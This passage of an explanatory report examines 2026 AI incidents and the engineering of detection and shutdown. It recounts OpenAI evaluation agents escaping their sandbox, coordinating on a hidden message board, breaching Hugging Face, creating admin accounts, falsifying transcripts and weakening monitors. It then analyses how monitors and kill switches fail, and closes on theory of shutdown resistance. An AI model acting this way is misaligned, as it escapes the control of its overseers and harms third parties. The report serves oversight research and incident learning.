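Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the tracking requirements are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry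 Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for some customers makes Foster's account more plausible.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version already includes it. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final text at the start of December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI gives at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

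If the Act passes, it will help officials find diverted chips but not disable them. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

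## How did detection and shutdown work in the incidents of 2026?

In the best-documented incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI controlled the machines its agents ran on and could have cut their power at any time. But it took until 20 July to find out that its own agents were responsible, and until 29 July to stop a checkpoint it had missed when it shut down the models involved.

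The agents were working on the ExploitGym hacking exercises, with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. It later invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's resulting *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

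### Six weeks of warnings

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using such a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the internal software store to exchange messages. On-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice in its technical report. Stopping the run would probably have caused little disruption, because no customers depend on an evaluation.

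The agents' activity overloaded the store on 4 July. The next day responders found the unauthorised administrator account, took the store offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running early on 6 July, and the security evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

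The leaders of the 5 July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI, although staff had seen one in late May and again on 27 June. The leaders therefore treated the problem as a compromised server. Rebuilding the store erased the old board as a side effect.

OpenAI replaced one configuration item and restarted the rest unchanged. The model was the same one it had trained during the weeks when agents could use the old board and reach the internet. Many of the model's exercises were probably still impossible, which OpenAI later identified as a main reason agents looked for ways out. A restart review of the model, its tasks and its tools together would have been more likely to catch these problems than a check of the store alone.

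OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post from the same day says "should" instead of "could". In a harsher letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, objects that the company let evaluations continue after both the June and the July alerts (Casar, 2026). His objection is accurate for June but slightly unfair to the July responders, who seem to have interrupted the security evaluations for about two days.

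### Two companies investigate the same intrusion

Agents first obtained secret data from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and connecting several of them revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's later report, says that several security tools had produced signals, but the company rated their urgency too low and didn't combine them while the attack was under way.

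The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. That was about 58 hours after they first obtained data. Hugging Face also replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained attack commands because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

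According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to security tests.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's agents were still running and had turned to OpenAI's internal network.

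At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of credentials for the software store. The alert was triggered by the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore discovered what its agents had done elsewhere only because they also attacked OpenAI.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after finding them in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the network name of OpenAI's software store.

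The agents carried no identifier that Hugging Face could have reported to their operator, so investigators had to match credentials, an outside account and a server name. If each agent had presented an ID that named OpenAI, Hugging Face could have called the company on 13 July, although agents that were hiding their activity might well have left it out.

OpenAI's records may also have been incomplete about when and why its agents stopped. Many of the agents in the attack stopped early on 12 July, when large parts of two batches with different start times ended simultaneously. METR doesn't know why. The cause may have been an ordinary time limit. OpenAI didn't yet know about the intrusion, so it can't have stopped the agents in response.

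### Ten days of stopping

OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, the agents' accounts and the models in stages.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 17:37 | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Ended six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts, and blocked ExploitGym from starting |
| By 23 July | Reported that all workloads using the model family were shut down, and locked the weights |
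| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down |

The first shutdowns came about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and created another administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. Part of the delay probably arose because the alert concerned credential use, and staff had to work out which evaluation had triggered it. If each run had used its own credential, staff could have identified the run directly from the alert.

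Agents had made or taken over the pods, repositories and accounts removed on 20 July. No owner had registered them, so responders had to search the live systems for them. Removing the accounts wasn't enough while agents held the stolen signing key.

Blocking ExploitGym from starting was a more lasting measure because it also prevented scheduled or automatic restarts. But it covered only one evaluation, and OpenAI couldn't assume that the others were safe. The company therefore first denied outside network access to every workload in that research environment, and later removed the software store from the environment. These measures also disrupted harmless research. Staff could have limited the disruption if they had known which jobs had used the message board or held stolen credentials.

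The entries for 23 and 25 July are hard to reconcile. If every workload in the family had ended by 23 July, only derivatives should have been left two days later. Perhaps the earlier stop covered running jobs and the later one also prohibited new ones, but OpenAI doesn't explain this. Either way, the first stop that explicitly included derivatives came five days after the discovery, which suggests that nobody had a ready list of them.

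The checkpoint found on 29 July is the clearest evidence that the inventory was incomplete. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced in an update to its first public statement on the incident that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted access to it. This may have been true, because the extra checkpoint belonged to the same family but was not necessarily a copy of the main model. The checkpoint had little traffic, so a search for busy workloads could easily have missed it.

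OpenAI also moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. This left fewer files that anyone could use to restart the model.

The public account of this shutdown comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour up to 13 July but not the company's response. Casar criticises this limit and asks on what basis OpenAI believes it has found every unauthorised action.

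### New rules for alerts

OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one model reads the reasoning that another writes down while it works. This monitoring could have raised the alarm earlier, but it didn't run on the evaluations involved in the intrusion. Before the incident, it covered many of OpenAI's large training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI now requires it for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of Astra's class, it also covers all other tool use.

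Under the new response rule, the monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. Once notified, responders have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity.

On 27 June the run continued because nobody judged that it had to stop. Under the new rule, a run with a severe alert should pause unless somebody can show that the alert is false. The drawback is that some harmless experiments will also pause, especially at night, when the person on call may not know the experiment.

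The rule still depends on someone answering, so OpenAI wants to automate the shutdown. At the end of August, it told two House Democrats that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It was also still building its tool to halt whole types of evaluation. A revised response plan is meant to set out who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

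OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team before the agents breached Hugging Face. When it later tested this by replaying the recorded activity, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

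The replay probably overstates how well the system would detect new kinds of behaviour, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitor's recall for the behaviour being replayed. The replay also tests only whether the monitor raises an alert, not whether staff then stop the run. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and staff investigated it correctly and let the run continue.

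Monitoring also depends on trustworthy records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Both can be true if the monitors read a log separate from the transcripts, which is a good reason to keep one that the agents can't access.

The monitor also has to stay on. Casar asks in the letter about reports that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied those reports. The Financial Times, citing OpenAI, later reported that agents had twice weakened monitoring systems in October 2026.

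### The September escape and Control Room

An incident on 20 September tested OpenAI's new monitoring. During training, a model used a gap in the network filtering to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. In July, more than a week had passed between the breach and the first useful alert.

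Stopping the model seems to have gone less well. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's "kill switch failed". If so, OpenAI had greatly improved its detection by September but still didn't have a reliable way to stop a model.

OpenAI has since built a central system to track and stop its research workloads. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains how it works:

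1. Every research job receives its own identifier. A job in which the model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification.
2. Before the software that runs the model produces output, it asks Control Room whether this job has permission.
3. If a person or the monitor has stopped the job, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more.

A stop takes effect within 35 seconds of the decision. The delay occurs because the software stores each permission briefly instead of rechecking it at every step. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

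Control Room combines an inventory with a way to shut jobs down. A job gets permission to run only if it is registered there, whereas a register that staff fill in can be wrong for months without anyone noticing. With such a system in July, OpenAI could probably have stopped every ExploitGym run within a minute of deciding to, though it would have needed lineage records to stop the derivatives as well.

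Control Room can block only software that requests its permission. A researcher, or an agent that has taken over a machine, could load an old checkpoint with software that doesn't. OpenAI therefore keeps searching for models that run outside the system. This search would have to find cases like the low-traffic checkpoint of 29 July, and OpenAI hasn't published how many such cases it finds.

If Control Room fails, models stop producing output until it works again. Mint's *How OpenAI’s New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk* calls this a fail-closed design. The design prevents an attacker from freeing the models by disabling the system, but an ordinary software fault would halt research across the company. OpenAI can accept this more easily for research than for a service that hospitals or banks rely on. When OpenAI announced the system, the fail-closed mode applied to research on its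 most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days.

Stopping the model's output also doesn't remove what the agents have already created. Responders would still have had to remove the 22 administrator accounts and the six pods, and any program that agents had started on another company's server would have kept running. OpenAI's own figure of 35 seconds is counted from the decision to stop, so it doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem or judge how serious it is.

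### Delays in the other cases

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost track of its tests. In July it disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The evaluations dated back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so up to about four months passed between the earliest of them and the disclosure. Anthropic discovered the problem before disclosing it, but the disclosure date alone doesn't show how long before.

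The incidents with more exact dates can be compared by how long the operator took to discover the event and then to stop it.

| Case | From event to discovery | From discovery to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator account in OpenAI's software store, 26 June | 9 days | Same day, when staff took the store offline |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, 11 July, on Hugging Face's side | At most about 58 hours | Within the same 58 hours |
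| The same intrusion, on OpenAI's side | 9 days | First runs the day before OpenAI made the connection, last known checkpoint 9 days after it |
| Escape during OpenAI's training, 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Kill switch reportedly failed |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had the agents' full reasoning on its own machines. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. The September result suggests that the main fault was in what OpenAI monitored, since discovery time fell from days to minutes once it monitored training runs of this kind.

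The comparison includes only incidents that somebody discovered and a company chose or was forced to disclose, so the longest delays may be missing. Better dates wouldn't remove this bias. The two OpenAI cases also differ in difficulty, since hundreds of agents acted together across many runs in July, while one model made contact with a chatbot in September.

### Developers pausing their own work

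In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion. It had also found that Astra, which wasn't involved in it, might have critical hacking capabilities, and its safety policy called for a pause at that level.

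eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that the pause was only partial. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, but continued smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards. It also moved staff to security and safety work, and reported significant costs and delays.

Anthropic similarly halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on 31 August.

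These pauses are good evidence that developers can halt valuable work when they decide to, even while competitors continue. They are weaker evidence that developers can shut systems down in an emergency. In a planned pause, staff choose the time, save a checkpoint and end the jobs on their list. Overlooking a job for a day may then do no harm, but in an emergency that job may be the one attacking another company.

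In July, OpenAI restarted the evaluations with a repaired software store and an unchanged model, and the agents were back online within about a day. After the September escape, it again paused the training of its most powerful models. This time it changed the approved configuration and cut the models off from the internet before resuming on 1 October.

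## How fast and how reliable must detection and shutdown be?

OpenAI stopped the agents and models involved in the July intrusion only after they had broken into Hugging Face. A shutdown must happen in time, and it must work when someone triggers it. Engineers in chemical plants and refineries have long calculated how fast and how reliable a shutdown must be. Their formulas are simple enough to try on AI systems, although some of the assumptions behind them may not hold there.

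### The time condition

A stop prevents serious harm only if:

detection time + decision time + action time < time until serious harm

Automatic protection in a chemical plant has to meet the same condition. If a valve must close when the pressure gets too high, the response time is the total time taken by the sensor, the control logic and the valve. The limit on this response time is called the process safety time. According to *SIF Response Time Calculations* (2026), a webinar from the IET, a British engineering institution, the response must stay within this limit under both IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry.

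OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 minutes for them to decide. Adding Control Room's 35 seconds brings the total to about 61 minutes. In July, agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. If that access is the serious harm, these steps would take about 8% of the available time.

The result depends on what counts as serious harm. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board on 11 July, 26 minutes after a server first disclosed its settings to them. An hour-long procedure that began with that disclosure would have finished too late to prevent the leak, but it could have prevented most of what the agents later did with the credentials. For the travel agency, serious harm might mean €90,000 in false refunds. A booking agent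 that pays out €100 a second would reach that sum in 15 minutes and €366,000 in 61 minutes.

When the clock starts also matters. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) measures process safety time from the moment the pressure or temperature crosses the trip point, because nobody may know when the original fault began. This works in a plant, where a sensor reads the pressure continuously. OpenAI's first 30 minutes similarly start when monitoring detects concerning activity, but an AI monitor can miss such activity for days. In July OpenAI took nine days to discover the intrusion, so even an instant decision and shutdown would have come too late.

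Engineers usually leave a margin, and a common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half of the process safety time. Dearden finds this somewhat arbitrary and would base the margin on how much the equipment is likely to slow down, for example because deposits make a valve stick. The 50% rule allows for the response time growing by 7% a year for ten years.

Stopping an AI system can also take longer as copies multiply and alerts accumulate. But the time until serious harm may shrink as well. A plant's designers rarely have to worry about this, because the same reaction in the same vessel does not speed up from year to year. If a later model could spread through a company's systems ten times as fast as the July agents, it would need at most 78 minutes. Even with the full 78 minutes, the 61-minute procedure would use 78% of the available time and break the 50% rule. An operator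 therefore has to estimate the available time again for each new model.

### A chain of probabilities

Even a fast procedure fails if one of its steps doesn't work. The instance has to be in the inventory, the monitor has to flag it, and the stop has to succeed. If the inventory covers 95% of instances, the monitor's recall is 80% and the stop works 99% of the time, the probability that all three go right is:

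0.95 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 0.75

Out of 1,000 instances that become dangerous, 950 are in the inventory, the monitor flags 760 of those, and the operator stops 752. Of the 248 that keep running, only eight do so because the stop failed.

A better switch would therefore help very little. A perfect one would raise the chain's success rate from 75% to 76%, while a complete inventory would raise it to 79% and increasing recall from 80% to 90% would raise it to 85%. Even 80% recall is probably optimistic. Few recall figures for AI monitors have been published, but Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 caught about half of malicious behaviour. With 50% recall, the chain would succeed only 47% of the time.

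Multiplying the three figures is valid only if each one applies to the instances that passed the step before. The 80% has to be the monitor's recall for instances in the inventory, and the 99% has to be the stop's success rate for instances the monitor has flagged. An operator who measured that success rate on idle test copies might find that the stop works less often on a dangerous agent in the middle of a task. The calculation also leaves out people who notice a problem without the monitor, such as the payment firm that called the travel agency.

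### A thousand copies

The 99% in the chain is for one instance. When an operator has to stop many copies of the same agent, a single survivor may be enough to continue the harm. If each of 1,000 copies stops with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the probability that all of them stop is:

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

If a shutdown command has a 1% chance of failing on each of 1,000 copies, independently of the others, the operator has about one chance in 23,000 of stopping them all, and on average ten copies survive. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 1,000, the operator would need a command that fails on only about one copy in 100,000.

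Repeating the command helps if the failures are random. A second attempt would leave an average of 0.1 copies running, and the probability that all had stopped would rise to about 90%. But if the ten remaining copies are on machines that the command can't reach, a second attempt will fail for the same reason, so staff have to find out where those copies are before they send the command again.

Real copies are rarely independent. They often share a credential, a network gateway or a service that starts them, and the operator can stop them all at that one point. If such a stop works 99% of the time, the probability that all 1,000 copies lose access is 0.99, compared with 0.00004 if each copy is stopped independently with the same reliability. In the other 1% of cases, however, all 1,000 keep their access. An operator can get most of the benefit of both methods by cutting off the shared credential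 first and then ending the copies one by one.

### Faults that wait until someone needs the stop

A shutdown command that nobody uses can stop working without anyone noticing until a test or an emergency. For example, the password that authorises it may expire, or an engineer may change a network rule that it depends on.

Safety engineers therefore calculate the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety function does not work when it is called on. If hidden faults arise at a constant average rate, a fault appears on average halfway between two tests and stays hidden for half the interval. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator, gives the resulting formula, which comes from IEC 61508:

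average probability of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

A stop that develops 0.1 hidden faults a year, or one every ten years, gives these results:

| Test interval | Average probability of failure | Fails about once in | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.05 | 20 demands | 1 |
| Three months | 0.0125 | 80 demands | 1 |
| One month | 0.004 | 240 demands | 2 |
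| One week | 0.001 | 1,040 demands | 3 |

The last column uses the IEC 61508 bands listed in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024). Level 1 means a probability of failure between 1% and 10%, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4. The travel agency couldn't claim level 3 just because it tests its stop every week, since the calculation covers only random hardware failures.

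HSE also limits the formula to functions needed at most once a year. It suits a shutdown of the whole service, but not the button that ends a single session, which staff may use every day. Daily use reveals faults in that button without a test, but the person who discovers a fault may need to stop the session at that moment.

A test also has to cover the part that is broken. In HSE's illustrative example, staff can fully test a safety valve only when the plant shuts down, every four years. With that test alone, the valve's average probability of failure is 0.032. Testing part of the valve's function every three months reduces this to 0.015. Even if staff repeated the partial test every hour, the figure would not fall below 0.014, because almost all the remaining risk comes from faults that the partial test can't find.

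AI operators have a similar temptation. Stopping one idle copy on a test server is quick and harmless. It shows that the command and its password work, but not whether the command reaches every machine or whether desired-state automation restarts the copies. A full drill would show both, but it would interrupt the service, so operators will probably run full drills less often than they should.

The 61508 Association gives a worked example of a system with three sensors and two valves that protects a plant from high pressure. The initial estimate is that the system fails once in 777 demands. After corrections for faults that several parts share and faults that tests miss, the estimate is once in 295. The valves account for 80% of those failures, and the control logic, the electronics that signal the valves to close, accounts for less than 0.1%.

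### What a hundred successful drills prove

Suppose the travel agency runs 100 full drills and the stop works every time. The observed failure rate is zero, but a stop that fails 3% of the time would still pass all 100 drills with a probability of:

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

The agency can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. This follows from the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that didn't appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

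It takes about 300 successful drills to show that a stop fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 to show that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. Few operators will run 3,000 full drills, so a claim of 99.9% reliability based only on drills is not credible. The agency could support such a claim by testing each component separately, but the claim would then depend on whether the components fail independently.

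The drills also have to resemble a real emergency. If staff always know the date and run them on a weekday morning, the 3% limit is poor evidence of how reliable a shutdown would be on a Saturday night. And if the agency replaces the harness after the 80th drill, only the last 20 tested the current system. Those 20 alone give a limit of about 14% (the rule of three gives 15%, which is slightly too high for so few drills).

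### Two stops with a common weakness

If one stop fails once in 100 demands, adding a second seems to make the system much safer. If the second is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both fail together only once in 10,000 demands:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

But the two stops may share a cause of failure. If a tenth of each stop's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, the probability that both fail becomes:

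0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

That is about once in 900 demands. The shared causes account for more than 90% of these failures, so making either stop more reliable in other respects has almost no effect. A third stop with the same weakness would reduce the rate only to about once in 1,000 demands.

The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2023) gives a fuller formula that also accounts for test timing. If staff test both stops on the same day, even independent stops fail together about once in 7,500 demands instead of once in 10,000, because both are most likely to have a hidden fault just before the test. Testing them on different dates can reduce this effect.

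A tenth is a cautious but ordinary assumption. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe a checklist from IEC 61508 that gives a shared fraction of 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. They distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several parts to that cause. If the root cause is a bad software update, for example, the coupling factor is running the same software. Other coupling factors they list include having the same staff, procedures and location.

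A monitor and a stop switch on the same cluster probably share most of their dependencies, which may include the network, storage, login system and administrators. The monitor can't stop the agent, but each can make up for a failure of the other. Staff can still use the switch if the monitor misses a problem and an outsider reports it. If the switch fails, the monitor can show that the agent is still running, so staff know to cut the power. When a shared login system fails, staff may lose both at once, along with any sign that the agent is still active.

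Refineries deal with this problem by separating the equipment. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a trade magazine for refinery engineers, explains that the safety system must share no sensors, logic or valves with the system that normally controls the plant. For an AI operator, the equivalent would be a shutdown switch on separate machines with its own network, passwords and administrators.

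Another defence is diversity, making the two stops work in different ways. For example, one might cancel credentials and the other cut power. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because it adds complexity and makes maintenance errors more likely. Small operators may have the same objection, since few of their staff will know both systems well.

A fail-closed design like Control Room's still has a common weakness, but the weakness causes unnecessary stops instead of leaving models unsupervised.

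### False alarms

An operator can raise recall by making the monitor more sensitive, but the monitor will also flag more harmless activity. Because dangerous activity is rare, a monitor with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms. People tend to overlook how rare the dangerous cases are, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a small office network with a million log entries and at most two intrusions a day. If the detector catches both intrusions but also raises 100 false alarms, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson expected that the person on duty would soon stop paying attention.

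The numbers are similar for AI agents. An operator might run 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which five are dangerous. A monitor with a recall of 80% flags four of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, it raises 100 false alarms, so the proportion of real alarms is:

4 ÷ (4 + 100) ≈ 4%

At 30 minutes per alarm, staff would need 52 hours a day to check them all. A rule to pause anything they can't clear within 30 minutes would pause a lot of harmless work because nobody had time to look at it. For 80% of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only one harmless session in 100,000. Axelsson arrived at about the same requirement for his network, and doubted that detectors could meet it while still catching most intrusions.

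A second check can reduce the number of false alarms that reach staff. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 5% of the false ones, staff receive about nine alarms a day, and 42% of them are real. But recall falls from 80% to 72%, which lowers the product of the probabilities in the chain from 75% to 68%. The second check also takes time, which the operator has to include in the time condition.

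### Human and automatic triggers

A program can order a stop within seconds, while a person may need half an hour just to understand the alert. If serious harm takes less time than that, only an automatic stop can prevent it. In other cases the choice depends on how likely the alert is to be real and how much harm a wrongful stop would do. Stopping at once is better than waiting for a person if:

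*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

Here *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *H* is the extra harm done during the wait, and *W* is the harm from a wrongful stop.

An agent that pays €100 a second in false refunds causes €180,000 of harm during a half-hour review. If a wrongful stop costs the travel agency €2,000 in lost bookings, an automatic stop is worthwhile once the alert has about a 1% chance of being real. Even the monitor whose alarms are real 4% of the time meets this condition. An agent that manages a hospital's appointments might do €10,000 of harm during the half-hour, while a wrongful stop might do €20,000. In that case, someone should review the alert before the agent is stopped, unless the alert is at least 67% likely to be real.

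These sums are invented, and money is a poor measure of the harm to a patient who misses treatment. An automatic stop also lets attackers shut down a service just by provoking a false alarm. If wrongful stops are frequent, staff may switch off the automatic trigger, and then it won't work in a real emergency.

An operator has options other than stopping at once or waiting for a person. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies instead. Refineries similarly use delayed stops. PTQ describes a case in which engineers simulated a steam plant whose safety system waits for a specified time before shutting the plant down. In less severe failures, the normal controls can correct the problem during the delay and avoid a shutdown that would disrupt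 the refinery.

For AI agents, a sensible compromise is to make the first response automatic but narrow. The program could suspend the refund tool within a second and call the manager, who then decides whether to stop the whole agent. A wrongful suspension delays a few refunds and is easy to reverse. If the manager doesn't answer within, say, ten minutes, the program stops the agent anyway. The operator needs this time limit to know whether the whole procedure is fast enough.

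### Failures that adapt

The formulas for test intervals and shared causes assume that parts fail at random and at a constant rate. For hardware, the 61508 Association calls this a useful approximation, but warns that real failure rates often differ from the norm by a factor of up to three in either direction. Software fits the assumption less well because it doesn't wear out. A stop command with a programming error fails every time certain conditions occur and works otherwise, so monthly tests that never create those conditions would never reveal the error.

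A capable AI system could violate the assumption more seriously. An agent might disable a shutdown switch because it is about to do something that would lead staff to use it, so the switch would be most likely to fail when it is needed. By contrast, a coming rise in pressure doesn't make a valve stick. In its incident report, OpenAI advises companies to assume that models may attack the "control environment itself" and to use several independent controls. In 1999, Axelsson expected that attackers would target detectors once they became common.

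Even a small chance of this outweighs the effect of frequent testing. Suppose staff test a stop monthly and its average probability of failure is 0.004. If the agent has disabled the stop beforehand in 5% of real emergencies, the total becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.004 ≈ 0.054

The stop now fails about once in 19 demands instead of once in 240. With weekly tests, the probability of failure per demand would still be about 0.051. Drills don't reveal the problem if the agent interferes with the switch only in a real emergency, so the rule of three no longer gives a reliable upper limit on that probability.

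An operator can still use the formulas to find weaknesses that don't depend on the agent's behaviour. If a stop is too slow or too unreliable even against random faults, it will be no better against an agent that interferes with it. To find weaknesses that do depend on the agent's behaviour, the operator needs tests in which someone tries to defeat the stop. OpenAI plans to have its own models regularly attack its research environments to test the security controls. A failed attack is encouraging, but the operator can't calculate a failure rate from it, because the next model may try something that the testers didn't.

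## Would an AI system resist being shut down?

Shutdown resistance is any behaviour by an AI system that prevents or delays its own shutdown. Disabling its own off switch is an extreme case. Researchers predicted this behaviour from theory long before any system was capable of it, and since 2025 they have also observed it in tests of commercial models. In the best-known test, clearly instructing the model to accept the shutdown removes nearly all of the resistance. Nobody yet knows whether a more capable model doing real work would follow that instruction.

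### Why most goals favour staying on

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple reason to worry that a machine might prevent this. The argument assumes only that a system chooses the actions that best advance its goal, so the system doesn't need to fear death. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch serves its goal.

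The same reasoning applies to calculating the digits of pi or selling flights. Many different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation or acquiring money. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. If the travel agency's booking agent selects actions only by how many bookings they produce, and it can cancel its own shutdown, cancelling will score higher than allowing the shutdown.

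A 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar turns this into a counting argument, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training, and Krakovna and Kramar treat them all as equally likely. They then imagine a new situation where the agent can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. For any goal that favours shutting down, swapping the values it gives to these two outcomes produces an equally likely goal that favours staying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to the future. If there is one such state, the chance that the agent shuts down is therefore at most a half, and if there are nine, it is at most about a tenth.

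Thorstad, a philosopher, rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal other people's pets doesn't need to be taught separately not to steal their albino snakes, and today's models also apply what they have learned to new cases. He adds that an agent may have several goals. If it cares about both bookings and its operator's wishes, staying on when the operator wants it off serves the first goal but harms the second, and the argument doesn't show which will prevail.

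Thorstad's objections concern shutdowns that would avert an existential catastrophe. An agent would resist such a shutdown only if it cared so little about people that it ignored an emphatic warning. The travel agency needs its agent to stop for much smaller reasons, such as a few wrong refunds. An agent with some regard for people might still judge those refunds less important than finishing its work. The objections therefore weaken the general argument but give less reassurance to an ordinary operator.

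### The off-switch game

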